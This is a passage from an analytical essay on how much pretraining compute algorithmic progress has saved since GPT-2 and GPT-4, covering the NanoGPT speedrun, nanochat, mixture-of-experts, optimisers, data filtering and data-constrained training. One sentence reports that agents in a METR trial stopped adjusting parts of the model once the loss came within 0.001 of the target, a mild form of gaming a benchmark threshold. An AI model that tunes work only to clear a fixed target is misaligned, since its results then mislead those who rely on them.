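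| Training compute | Parameters under the old rule | Tokens under the old rule | Compute wasted by the old rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 × 10^22 FLOP | 71 billion | 49 billion | A factor of about 4 |
| 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 11 trillion | 320 billion | A factor of about 60 |

At 10^20 FLOP, the mistake wastes compute by a factor of only about 1.2, which helps explain why it lasted two years. GPT-4's leaked total of 13 trillion training tokens suggests that OpenAI had corrected it by the time it trained that model.

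### How well the total holds up

The total for 2012 to 2023 fell from 6,930× in the study's first version to 3,360× in the current one. The abstract by Gundlach and colleagues for the 2026 ICML conference still has the older figure, with close to 90% of it, on a logarithmic scale, from scale-dependent changes. The current total is the product of 352× from replacing LSTMs with Transformers that follow the old allocation rule, 3.7× from correcting the rule, and only 2.6× from everything else. The current abstract is also more cautious, since it gives no total and claims to account for "the majority" of the gains. That is true on a logarithmic scale but leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained.

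Even the new total is mostly extrapolation. Epoch AI notes that the first version drew conclusions about 10^23 FLOP from experiments that stopped at 10^18, and below 10^17 for the LSTMs. In a sensitivity test, Gundlach and colleagues held the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed and changed the gap between the two exponents by 25% in each direction. The total then ranged from 485× to 35,860×. The middle of the extrapolation has some outside support, because Sanderson and colleagues, whom they cite, estimated the Transformer's advantage at 20× to 50× at around 10^19 FLOP.

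The comparison may also have put the LSTMs at a disadvantage, because thousands of people have spent years tuning Transformers at every size and hardly anyone has done this for LSTMs. But the passages were only 128 tokens long, and an LSTM's fixed-size memory is less of a handicap on short passages. I expect longer passages would favour the Transformer.

That sensitivity matters a good deal for the history of the field, but less for a thousandfold reduction from GPT-4, because GPT-4 was already a Transformer.

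### Mixture-of-experts

The most doubtful figure in the reconstruction is the 2× for mixture-of-experts. Gundlach and colleagues took it from older comparisons and assumed it holds at every scale. Two larger sets of experiments contradict both the figure and the assumption.

Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, trained over 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters at the Chinese company Ant Group. In one set of runs, they kept the computation per token constant and varied the number of experts from 2 to 256. Loss fell as the share of experts used for each token fell, down to 0.8%, the lowest they tried. They also found that loss was lowest when experts were small enough for several to process each token, but rose again when there were too many tiny experts.

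Their fitted formula predicted that a model with about 3% of its experts active would be over 7× more compute-efficient than a dense model at 10^22 FLOP. To check this, they trained a model with 17.5 billion parameters, 0.85 billion of them active, on a trillion tokens. It slightly outperformed a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters trained on the same text. The two runs took roughly 5 × 10^21 and 4 × 10^22 FLOP, close to the budget used in the prediction.

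By the same formula, the gain from a given design doubles with each thousandfold increase in compute. The gain is 7.8× at 2.1 × 10^22 FLOP and would be about 16× at GPT-4's training compute, though nobody has tested the formula at that scale.

Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, estimate a much larger advantage of 20× at 10^20 FLOP and over 40× beyond 10^25 FLOP. They argue that older studies found little benefit because those studies trained models of every size on the same amount of text and made each expert as large as an ordinary layer. But their figures come from curves fitted to about 100 runs on at most 130 billion tokens, and those curves have an irreducible loss of 0.47, far below the 1.7 to 1.9 that most other fits find. For similarly sparse models at 10^20 FLOP, the formula from Tian and colleagues gives only about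 5.5×. The lower figure is safer because it has passed a test on a large model.

If the leak is right, GPT-4 had this advantage too, because it used two of its sixteen experts for each token. For a model like that, the formula gives a gain of 3× to 5× at GPT-4's budget, depending on the size of the experts. A modern design that gains 7.8× at the smaller budget would therefore improve on GPT-4's by a factor of only 1.6 to 2.6.

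### Newer architectures and optimisers

Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, compared dense Transformers with xLSTM, a modern version of the LSTM. They trained 672 models of up to 7 billion parameters, with budgets from 2.8 × 10^18 to 8.5 × 10^22 FLOP, and xLSTM had the lower loss throughout. So the old LSTM's shallow slope can't be an unavoidable weakness of models that read one token at a time.

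xLSTM's advantage seems to come from needing less computation per parameter. In a Transformer, the computation for attention grows with the square of the passage length, whereas xLSTM's equivalent grows in proportion to the length. A developer can therefore train a larger xLSTM with the same compute. With the best split of compute between model size and training data for each design, models of the same size had nearly the same loss. The advantage should increase with passage length; most of these runs used 8,192 tokens.

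Claimed speedups from new optimisers have shrunk under careful testing. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) found in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* that many reported twofold speedups over AdamW relied on comparisons with a poorly tuned AdamW. Changing only the learning rate in one widely copied AdamW recipe made training up to twice as fast. When they tuned eleven optimisers with equal care, the best, including Muon, were up to 1.4× faster than AdamW for models with 0.1 billion parameters but only 1.1× faster for models with 1.2 billion.

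Studies disagree on which optimiser is best. Semenov and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, found that two other optimisers, AdEMAMix and MARS, did best in their larger runs of a 720-million-parameter model. Wen and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to batch size (how much text the model reads between adjustments) and tuning. For the 13-billion-parameter target, the ranking matters less than the decline in optimisers' advantage as models grow. An optimiser that does well in a small run of a public script may have lost most of its advantage at that size.

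### Better data

Unlike these comparisons, *pretraining progress is mostly data* (Dwarkesh Patel and Han, 2026) also varied the training text. It took a representative public training recipe and a public dataset for each stage from 2019 to 2025 and trained models on the combinations, with budgets of up to 10^19 FLOP. Because losses on different datasets are not comparable, it measured the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice.

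At 10^19 FLOP, switching from GPT-2's recipe to that of OLMo-2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, gave a 3.7× gain. Switching from OpenWebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to, to the heavily filtered UltraFineWeb gave a 12× gain. Multiplied, these come to 44×, but making both changes together gave about 15× over the six years, or 1.57× a year.

So Gundlach and colleagues probably left out one of the largest gains, at least for a developer who measures success by benchmarks. That gain may not carry over to GPT-4's level. The ten benchmarks favor clean English prose, and models trained on The Pile, which is rich in code, patents and scientific papers, did worse on them than models trained on OpenWebText. Patel and Han also expect filtering to matter less for large models, which have room to store mediocre text too. Forethought cites a study which found that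 with enough compute, it's best not to filter at all. A 13-billion-parameter model is somewhere between these cases, and I don't think runs of 10^19 FLOP can show how much of the 12× gain would remain at that size.

### What is left at 2 × 10^22 FLOP

The 3,360× total applies to a budget of roughly 10^22 FLOP, which is close to the target and matches a notable model in 2023 on the trend that Gundlach and colleagues use. But anyone who downloads nanoGPT already has a Transformer and can simply use the Chinchilla split, so only the last 2.6× of that total is left to gain. Replacing the assumed 2× for mixture-of-experts with 7.8× raises the remaining gain to about 10×. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives a similar figure, probably less than 10×, for improvements to the learning algorithm since 2018.

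A more generous estimate multiplies the combined 15× saving from recipe and data by 7.8× for mixture-of-experts, which gives nearly 120× relative to an unimproved script with 2019's data. This assumes that the gains do not overlap and that the 15× holds at a budget 2,000 times larger. Reaching 1,000× would take about another factor of 8.

The measured gains are much smaller relative to GPT-4 than to a 2019 script, because OpenAI's 2022 recipe already included whatever normalisation, optimiser settings and data filtering OpenAI had worked out by then, and apparently mixture-of-experts as well. These experiments can't measure how much better today's best data is than OpenAI's was. They also leave out private methods and post-training. Post-training may help considerably on benchmarks. Ho and Berg, cited by Gundlach and colleagues, estimate that the move to reasoning models is equivalent to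 about ten times more pretraining compute.

A new scale-dependent method could still make up the difference, but it would help less on a small budget. Suppose a future design improves on the Transformer as the Transformer improved on the LSTM, with a multiplier that grows 2.4-fold for every tenfold increase in compute. If it were worth 1,000× in a run of GPT-4's size, it would be worth only about 70× in a run of 2.1 × 10^22 FLOP. A laboratory could therefore truthfully report a 1,000× gain that someone with $30,000 to spend would not get.

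## Speed records from small public codebases

Since 2024, programmers have competed publicly in the NanoGPT speedrun to train a small language model as fast as they can, and each record comes with its code. The contest is hosted in modded-nanogpt, a repository that Keller Jordan built from Karpathy's training scripts. Entrants must use eight H100s to train a model to a loss of 3.28 on held-out text from FineWeb, a public collection of web pages. The model has about 124 million parameters, like the smallest version of GPT-2, and Karpathy's own reproduction of that version reached the same loss in 45 minutes.

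Entrants may change almost anything except the stream of training and test tokens, according to a copy of the repository's rules in Ecosyste.ms' *Modded-NanoGPT*. Since the loss varies from run to run, they must also submit enough runs to show that their average loss is 3.28 or lower. Fixing the tokens makes the contest a clean test of methods, but it rules out gains from better data or a better tokeniser. In January 2025 one contributor's run took 2.77 minutes, when the official record was 2.99, but it didn't count because it used a different tokeniser.

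| Date | Record | Speedup since the start | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 minutes | – | Karpathy's baseline |
| October 2024 | 24.9 minutes | 1.8× | The Muon optimiser |
| November 2024 | 5.03 minutes | 9× | A faster implementation of attention |
| January 2025 | 2.99 minutes | 15× | Several small changes at once |
| March 2026 | 1.43 minutes | 31× | Dozens of small changes |
| June 2026 | 77.5 seconds | 35× | Changes found by an automated system |
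| October 2026 | 6.7 seconds | 400× | Retrieved n-gram hints |

In the last step, *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) cut the record from 39.9 seconds to 6.7 by giving the model hints retrieved from n-grams, which are runs of a few consecutive tokens. A table of which token usually follows each n-gram predicts the next token fairly well with almost no arithmetic, so the network presumably has fewer of these short-range patterns to learn. At $2 per GPU-hour, the run costs about three cents.

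### Where the ideas came from

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, used an AI coding tool to help classify the first 77 records by the origin of each one's main idea. Thirty-six contributors set these records between May 2024 and March 2026. Ideas imported directly from a paper or software library together gave a 6.7× speedup, ideas adapted with significant changes gave 3.0×, and ideas invented in the speedrun itself gave 1.6×. On a logarithmic scale, imports account for a little over half of the total 31× speedup and inventions for about a seventh.

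METR also graded how hard each idea was to find. Shallow and moderate ideas together gave about 21× of the 31×, leaving a factor of only 1.5 for the deep ones. The shallow changes included installing a newer version of PyTorch, the software library the script runs on, and adopting FlexAttention, a ready-made PyTorch tool that cut the time by 30%.

The first 20 records cut the time 15-fold in less than eight months, and Muon was the only invention among them. The next 57 took 14 months to halve the time again, and a third of them were inventions. Much of the early progress therefore came from updating an outdated script. Rotary position encoding and several other imported ideas had appeared in papers by 2021, so OpenAI could have used them in GPT-4. The adapted and invented ideas are more likely to be improvements on GPT-4's recipe, and their combined speedup is less than 5×.

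After staying near three minutes from January to July 2025, the record fell by another 20% in three months. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, by the contributor behind most of those changes, lists sixteen of them with a rough estimate of the seconds each one saved. Some are general ideas about training. For example, FineWeb documents can run to 70,000 tokens, and a training step covered only 262,144, so a single document could make up a quarter of the text in a step. Giving each chip the openings of at least sixteen different documents saved about three seconds. This problem is smaller in larger runs, which read millions of tokens per step.

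Other changes on the list depend on the exact set-up. The model has a few dozen single numbers that weight its internal connections, and storing 56 or 72 of them was faster than storing 64, perhaps because of how the chip reads memory. That saved 1.5 seconds. Dropping part of the first layer saved about as much, after a test showed that this particular model performed almost as well without it.

The same contributor doesn't work in AI and had studied language models for about six months in their spare time. Two leading contributors, possibly including people already mentioned, told METR that they had each spent $3,000 to $4,000 on computing across all their records. One of them said, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute."

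### Muon

Muon is the clearest example of an idea that began in the speedrun and spread to large models. Most of a Transformer's parameters belong to matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. For each matrix, training produces a gradient, a table of the same shape that shows how to adjust every number to lower the loss. AdamW, the usual optimiser, chooses the step size for each number separately. Muon works on the matrix as a whole:

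1. It adds the new gradient to a fading sum of earlier ones, called the momentum, which smooths out the noise of individual batches.
2. It treats the result as a product U S Vᵀ. Any matrix can take this form, in which U and V contain perpendicular directions and S contains a strength for each direction.
3. It sets all the strengths to roughly 1, which leaves U Vᵀ.
4. It multiplies this by the learning rate and subtracts it from the parameters.

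The usual explanation for why this helps is that a typical gradient has a few strong directions and many weak ones. Evening out the strengths lets the model learn from the weak directions too.

Computing U, S and V exactly at every step would take too long. Muon instead scales the matrix so that no strength is above 1, and then applies this formula five times:

X → 3.4445 X − 4.7750 (XXᵀ)X + 2.0315 (XXᵀ)²X

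The formula needs only matrix multiplication, which GPUs do very fast. It leaves the directions unchanged and turns each strength s into 3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵. After five rounds, strengths of 0.01, 0.1 and 1 all become about 0.7. Other coefficients would make the strengths converge to exactly 1, but small strengths would take more rounds to get there. The contributors found that the variation left by the faster coefficients hardly matters.

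The method drew on a theoretical paper by Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse and on an earlier speed contest for image recognition. According to Ecosyste.ms, it produces about 1.5 times as much learning per token in the speedrun and takes less than 2% more time. When Jordan and Bernstein introduced it, the record fell from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes, a 1.26× speedup.

According to METR, the developers of two large Chinese models, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, have since used Muon. This shows that the optimiser still works at that size, but it is little evidence of how much it saves, because even the 1.1× speedup that Wen and colleagues measured at 1.2 billion parameters would be welcome to a company spending tens of millions of dollars on training.

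### Fewer operations or faster ones

Nearly all of the speedrun's gain up to early 2026 came from reducing FLOP. By January 2025 the time had fallen 15-fold, while the training text had fallen from 10 billion tokens to 0.73 billion, a factor of 14. Programmers can also save time without reducing FLOP, by keeping the chips busier or calculating with less precise numbers, but such savings come to a factor of only about 1.1 over the full two years. Karpathy's baseline software was already efficient, so there was little left to gain this way.

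The contest also has a medium track, in which a model of about 350 million parameters has to reach a loss of 2.92. The gains there have been slightly smaller.

Estimates of the total progress since OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 are further apart. METR cites estimates of 707× by Parker Whitfill and about 75× by Hans Gundlach, who also led the side-by-side experiments with old and new methods. Yet Whitfill and Gundlach both find that the FLOP needed fell by a factor of 1.6 to 1.7 a year, which compounds to between 27× and 41× over seven years.

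They therefore disagree mostly about how much faster the same operations now run. Whitfill estimates training time on fixed hardware, so the 707× includes the gains from 16-bit arithmetic and FlashAttention, a way of computing attention with less traffic to and from memory. Gundlach estimates cost. After allowing for cheaper chips and fewer operations, the drop from OpenAI's bill in 2019 to Karpathy's in 2024 leaves a factor of only about 2 for better use of the hardware. The chips OpenAI rented in 2019 already did 16-bit arithmetic, which probably explains part of the gap. Only the 27× to 41× is a reduction in training compute.

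### nanochat and the price of GPT-2

Karpathy's other script, nanochat, targets a score on the CORE benchmark instead of a loss. CORE combines 22 tests of reasoning and knowledge on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The largest GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, scores 0.2565. OpenAI trained it for a week on 32 of Google's TPU v3 machines, which cost about $43,000 at the rental price of $8 an hour each. In January 2026, nanochat beat GPT-2's score in the three-hour, $73 run that Willison reports. Analytics Vidhya's *Karpathy’s Autoresearch* (2026) reports that the time was down to two hours by March. At the same hourly rate, that run would cost a little under $50.

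A sample run in nanochat's documentation on Mintlify used 4.33 × 10^19 FLOP and took 10,949 seconds. Each H100 averaged half its peak 16-bit rate, which is good for such a short script, though some of the arithmetic ran at 8 bits, which is faster.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* offers a possible breakdown of the 600-fold fall in cost:

| Source of the saving | Factor | Basis |
|---|---|---|
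| Cheaper hardware | 6× | About 30% more FLOP per dollar each year for seven years |
| Better learning algorithm | 5× | A guess, consistent with a ceiling of about 10× since 2018 |
| Software optimisation | 2.5× | A guess |
| Better training text | 8× | A guess that brings the product to 600 |

The essay presents this as a plausibility check by a non-expert who had not looked closely at the code. Only the hardware factor is based on data, and it also agrees with the prices of the actual machines. A TPU v3 machine could do 4.2 × 10^14 FLOP per second for $8 an hour, and an H100 can do 9.9 × 10^14 for about $3, which is 6.3 times as many operations per dollar. Using the H100's 8-bit speed would double that ratio.

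Only the guesses of 5× for the algorithm and 8× for the text affect training compute, and they multiply to 40×. Karpathy believes that GPT-2 was trained on about 100 billion tokens, counting repeats. If so, its training took 9 × 10^20 FLOP, and the sample nanochat run used 21 times less. The remaining 29× of the fall in cost would come from cheaper and better-used chips, which is about twice the essay's estimate for them. Patel and Han found a combined gain of 15× from recipe and text at a slightly smaller budget.

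So of the 600×, between 15× and 40× is a real saving in operations. How much of that saving comes from the algorithm and how much from the text is much less certain. FineWeb-Edu, the educational web text that nanochat trained on, suits tests of reasoning and knowledge better than the Reddit-linked pages used to train GPT-2. The data's share of the saving would probably look smaller if the models were compared by their losses on ordinary text.

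### What AI agents have added

Both scripts have become test beds for AI agents, because an experiment takes minutes and the score is a single number. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents could reproduce each of 19 speedrun records, starting from the code of the previous record. The best models of the time struggled even with detailed hints about what to change.

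By early 2026, four official records credited an AI system alongside a human. METR rated all four as shallow or moderate, although one system found that the compiled code was ignoring one of the script's settings, a bug that people had missed for months.

In March 2026 Karpathy released autoresearch, which runs experiments in a simple loop. According to *An Open Book on Recursive Self-improvement* (2026), an agent edits a single file containing a simplified nanochat and trains for five minutes on one GPU. If the change lowers the loss, the agent keeps it. Otherwise the agent reverts it and tries another. Dozens of people and hundreds of their agents later pooled their results in a project called autoresearch@home.

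Recursive, a company that builds automated research systems, reported in *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) that its system had beaten that community's best solution, which needed about 1.3 times as much training time to reach the loss from Karpathy's first overnight run. The system also cut the speedrun record from 79.7 to 77.5 seconds.

Recursive's other experiment is closer to the situation of someone with only a basic script. The company gave its system a plain Transformer with AdamW, which reached a loss of 1.059 bits per byte in five minutes. The system brought this down to 0.934, slightly better than the community's 0.937. Its training data may have included many of the community's tricks, as Recursive acknowledges. This makes little difference to someone who wants a good recipe, since public knowledge is free to use, but it matters more for judging whether such systems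 can find unpublished improvements.

Evidence up to August 2026 gives little sign that AI agents can find new ideas for speeding up training. Prime Intellect, a company that trains open models, ran agents on a version of the nanoGPT speedrun in which only the optimiser and its settings can change, and speed is measured in training steps instead of seconds. *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes about 10,000 training runs over two weeks in the spring. The best agent reached the target loss in 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the best human entry. The agents were good at tuning and at combining published methods, but when Prime Intellect told them to try only new ideas, they failed to improve on the baseline.

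Those runs took about 14,000 hours on H200 chips, which do arithmetic at the same rate as H100s. The agents therefore used almost a thousandth of GPT-4's training compute to reduce the number of training steps for one small model by 2%.

Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reports a larger trial from August, with 153 runs by 18 models and no internet access. The agents started from a script that needed 3,290 steps, when the best human claim was 2,600. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726 in just under nine days, closing 82% of the gap. The next best model, Opus 5, closed 54%. Prime Intellect found no fundamentally new method in any run. Most models found similar ideas, and the best ones did better because they ran more careful experiments, such as retesting rejected ideas after the recipe had changed. Even the human record is only a 1.27× improvement on the starting script,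 so this track offered little room for improvement.

METR estimates that a 1% improvement in the speedrun takes about 16 hours of human labour, which costs about $2,500. It based this estimate on interviews with two contributors and an AI model's estimates of the effort behind each record. An agent's "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which it achieves as much as people would for the same money, with the agent achieving more on smaller budgets and people achieving more on larger ones.

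METR gave six models up to $10,000 each, including GPU costs, and started them from a March 2026 speedrun record. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no gains that held up in a retest. GPT-5.5 made the training about 1% faster and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, which gave them horizons of $2,300 and $3,300. These figures depend heavily on the price of human work. If a 1% gain actually costs $1,000 of human work, both horizons fall below $200. The speedrun's maintainer would have accepted about 70% of the two models' changes but called them "mostly fiddling with knobs" and less useful for training other models.

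METR's method assumes that progress comes in small, regular steps, as it did between January 2025 and April 2026, when no single record gained more than 8%. By that method, at $2,500 per 1% gain, the sixfold gain from Brunborg's n-gram hints should have cost about $450,000.

### From GPT-2's size to GPT-4's

By the 6 × N × D rule, Karpathy's 45-minute baseline took 7.4 × 10^18 FLOP, and the three-minute record of January 2025 took about 5 × 10^17. GPT-4's training took 3 million times as much compute as the baseline and 40 million times as much as the record. Even a target of a thousandth of GPT-4's compute is thousands of times what either run used, and about 500 times what nanochat's sample run used.

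The repository contains one direct test of whether its methods carry over to a larger model. In October 2024, contributors scaled the then-current version up to 1.5 billion parameters and matched the largest GPT-2 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages. The run cost $233, compared with $576 for Karpathy's reproduction, a gain of 2.5×. At 124 million parameters, the speedup at that point was about 3.5×. The comparison is rough because one figure measures cost and the other speed, but most of the gain remained after a twelvefold increase in size. Reaching 13 billion parameters would take another increase of almost ninefold, and the repository has no test at that size.

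Jordan agrees that some of the tricks are unlikely to scale, especially those that impose extra structure on the network. The n-gram hints may be among them. A model with a loss of 3.28 still has much to learn about which words usually follow each other, so a lookup table helps it a great deal. A model near GPT-4's level has learned nearly all of that, and most of its remaining improvement depends on longer passages and on facts. On the other hand, DeepSeek, a leading Chinese laboratory, has worked on a related design called Engram, and an earlier speedrun record borrowed from it. A small model short of room for facts also needs more storage, which a lookup table adds with little extra computation. Nobody has yet shown how much of the sixfold gain would remain in a larger model.

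Years of competition to reach one target also produce gains that don't help with anything else. Some of the agents in METR's trial stopped adjusting part of the model once the loss came within 0.001 of the target. nanochat's documentation recommends a milder version of this. GPT-2's score falls between what a 24-layer and a 26-layer model reach with normal training, so entrants can train the larger one for less than the usual time and stop just above GPT-2's score. This is fair in a race, but it does not reduce the compute needed to train any other model.

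Neither script provides much evidence about learning broad knowledge. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 124 million parameters can store about 250 million bits, less than 2% of Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate for English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. It can reach 3.28 mostly by learning grammar, common phrases and the usual topics of web pages. A method that speeds this up may not reduce the hundred or so exposures a model needs to learn a rare fact. nanochat's benchmark does test knowledge, but GPT-2's score is only about a quarter of the way from random guessing to a perfect score.

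## Experiments on learning from less data

A developer can train a model on less text in two ways. One is to get more out of a fixed amount of text, which nearly always takes more compute. The other is to choose better text, which reduces both the data and the compute needed.

The difference follows from the 6 × N × D rule, because D counts a token each time the model processes it. Ten passes over 100 million tokens take as much compute as one pass over a billion. The main ways to get more from scarce text are extra passes, larger models and groups of models, all of which require more compute.

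### Repeating the same text

*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, from 2023, is still the usual reference on repeating training data. It covers more than 400 training runs with models of up to 9 billion parameters. A model with 8.7 billion parameters had only 0.5% higher loss when trained on four passes over 44 billion tokens than when trained on a single pass over 178 billion.

The fitted formula converts repeated text into an equivalent amount of fresh text:

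D′ = U + 15U × (1 − e^(−(R−1)/15))

In the formula, U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of passes over them, and D′ is the number of fresh tokens that would be worth as much. Four passes over a text are worth as much as one pass over 3.7 times as much fresh text, and sixteen passes are worth 10.5 times as much. Returns fall off quickly after that, and the formula limits the value of repetition to 16 times the original text. Getting the lowest loss from 100 million tokens took 20 to 60 times more parameters and passes than the compute-optimal run, and about 7,000 times more compute.

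After too many passes, a model memorises its training text and predicts new text less well. The formula leaves out this overfitting. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) avoided the problem by comparing each repeated run with runs on fresh text, using models of 23 to 361 million parameters. A token in the second pass was worth 87% to 102% of a fresh one. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half that of fresh ones after about 2.7 × (D/N)^0.24 passes, or 5.5 passes when D/N is 20 tokens per parameter.

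Larger models overfit after fewer passes over the same text. With a billion distinct tokens, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. Repeating one block of text several times before moving to the next gave a much higher loss than spreading the repeats out.

### Strong regularisation and ensembles

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked in *Pre-training under infinite compute* how low the loss could go if text were scarce and compute were unlimited. They used only 200 million tokens from DCLM, a public collection of filtered web text. With ordinary settings, even the best choice of model size and number of passes over the data soon led to overfitting, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

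Their first remedy was weight decay, which discourages memorisation by shrinking every parameter slightly at each training step. The usual setting is 0.1, but their larger models needed 3.2. With that change, loss kept falling as models grew. Their second remedy was an ensemble, in which they trained several models separately on the same text and averaged the predictions. The models make partly different mistakes, so averaging cancels some of them out.

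| Recipe for 200 million tokens | Estimated lowest loss | Data efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary weight decay, one model | 3.75 | 1× |
| Strong weight decay, one model | 3.43 | 2.29× |
| Ensemble of 300-million-parameter models | 3.27 | – |
| Ensemble of much larger models | 3.17 | 5.17× |

Data efficiency here means how many times more text the ordinary recipe would need to reach the same loss. The 5.17× figure is an extrapolation to infinitely many, infinitely large models. The best ensemble that Kim and colleagues trained, five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, reached 3.75×, and their best single model reached 2.09×. The ordinary recipe already repeats its text, so these gains come on top of those from repetition.

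The extrapolation to many models has some support. The gap between an ensemble's loss and that of an infinite ensemble was roughly inversely proportional to the number of models, and *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026) reports nearly the same rate. The extrapolation to more text is less certain. Kim and colleagues found similar gains with up to 1.6 billion tokens, and their fitted curves predict that the gains continue, but GPT-4 was reportedly trained on 8,000 times as many tokens.

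An ensemble also takes more compute to run, because every model in it has to process every token. Kim and colleagues avoided this by training one model with 300 million parameters on a mix of the original text and text generated by an ensemble of eight models. This model kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement over a single model.

The researchers also used the methods to train Meta's 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 further on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight models trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, compared with 39.2% for ordinary training on 73 billion tokens. Part of that gain came from using smaller batches, and the starting model had already learned from a great deal of text.

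### Diffusion language models

GPT-4 and most other language models predict text from left to right. A masked diffusion model instead learns to fill in randomly hidden tokens using the text on both sides. Training hides different tokens on each pass, so the same passage provides many different prediction tasks.

In *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained 100 diffusion models and 100 left-to-right models on 25 to 100 million tokens, with up to 800 passes over the data. With 100 million tokens, the left-to-right models did best after 50 passes, while the diffusion models were still improving at 500 and ended with a lower loss. But left-to-right models are the better choice when text is plentiful and compute is scarce, because diffusion models can need up to 16 times more compute to match their loss when each token appears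 only once.

Most of diffusion models' advantage on scarce text also seems to come from better protection against overfitting. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with models of 257 million parameters. At the usual weight decay, the diffusion model had a loss of 3.60 and the left-to-right model 3.88. With strong weight decay, the losses were 3.48 and 3.42. The diffusion figures are upper bounds on the true loss, so the two kinds of model are about equal under strong weight decay. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) likewise attributes the benefit mainly to the random hiding of tokens, and reports that left-to-right models can match it with suitable regularisation.

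Hiding some tokens during training helps left-to-right models a little. When Xu and colleagues trained such models on both intact and partly hidden text, the gain was equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much data. The method required an extra pass through the model for every batch.

### The Slowrun

Q Labs, a research company, runs the Slowrun, a counterpart to the NanoGPT speedrun. Entrants get 100 million tokens of FineWeb and unlimited compute, and the lowest loss wins. The organisers measure data efficiency by looking up how much text ordinary nanochat models need to reach the same loss.

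In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) report a factor of 12.9. They trained a model with 1.8 billion parameters in short cycles of two passes over the data. In each cycle the learning rate started high, which pushed the model towards a new solution, and then fell so that the model settled. They saved a copy at the end of every cycle and, after the first few cycles, also trained each copy to imitate the one before it. Five runs gave 480 copies. They combined the copies' predictions, using a small set of held-out text to set the weight of each copy.

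The 12.9-fold figure overstates the gain from the extra passes. By the organisers' conversion, one pass with the Slowrun model already matches a reference model trained on 2.3 times as much text, presumably because the Slowrun recipe is better. Four passes match one trained on about 4 times as much. The remaining factor of 3.2 came from hundreds more passes and the ensemble.

This gain took a lot of compute. The five runs made 960 passes in total over 100 million tokens, so they processed 96 billion tokens to match the loss of a nanochat model trained on 1.29 billion. Even if the two models were the same size, that would take 75 times more compute. The 6 × N × D rule gives a total of 1.0 × 10^21 FLOP, but the true figure is about twice that because each token goes through ten of the model's 30 layers five times. That is roughly a tenth of the compute available for training a GPT-4-level model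 if the total were cut a thousandfold. The last part of the gain took the most compute, since going from 256 passes to 960 raised the reduction in data only from 12.0 times to 12.9 times.

### BabyLM

The BabyLM Challenge is an annual contest to train models on roughly the number of words a child hears. The main track allows 100 million words and a smaller one allows 10 million. In 2025 the organisers also limited training to about ten passes through the text, because entrants with enough compute for more passes had done better the year before. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* that new architectures and training objectives worked best. Putting the text in a chosen order, the most popular approach, was less effective.

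The winners included a diffusion model, a mixture-of-experts model and one that learned from a teacher's feedback. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) reports that the winner on language tasks in the 10-million-word track was a model that filled in hidden words and adjusted which ones to hide as it trained. Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) announced in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* that the 2026 round keeps both word limits and adds a track for English, Dutch and Chinese.

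One of the BabyLM organisers' baselines for the main track has about 120 million parameters and processes 1.6 billion tokens in training, which takes 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP, or about $2 of computing. These models are far less capable than GPT-4. The tests cover grammar, simple knowledge of the world and resemblance to human readers. The organisers considered testing models with written prompts but concluded that models trained on so little text can't reliably learn from examples in a prompt, citing evidence that this ability appears only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. BabyLM shows that models can learn grammar from about as many words as a child encounters, but it provides much less evidence about the broad knowledge that GPT-4's exams require.

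### Choosing better text

Developers can also save compute by filtering out less useful pages. Hugging Face, which published the FineWeb web dataset in 2024, made its best-known filtered version, FineWeb-Edu. A language model rated several hundred thousand web pages for educational value, and a small classifier trained on those ratings scored the rest. Keeping only the high-scoring pages cut the dataset from 15 trillion tokens to about 1.3 trillion. In tests with 1.8-billion-parameter models trained on 350 billion tokens, the filter raised MMLU scores from 33% to 37%, and models trained on FineWeb-Edu needed about a tenth as many tokens to reach the same MMLU score as models trained on the older C4 collection.

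DCLM comes from a contest in which the training recipe stays the same and only the text varies. The organisers' 7-billion-parameter model, trained on 2.6 trillion tokens, scored 64% on MMLU. Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters scored 66% but used 6.6 times as much compute. The gap in compute reflects more than data quality, because Meta trained a small model on 15 trillion tokens to make it cheap to run, and the last several trillion improved it only slightly.

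For newer collections, the best controlled figure is Patel and Han's 12× for UltraFineWeb, a 2025 dataset. How much filtering helps depends on the original text. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* found that filtering helped mainly with noisy text, and that mixing in Python code could roughly double the effective size of a limited English dataset, even on tests of ordinary language.

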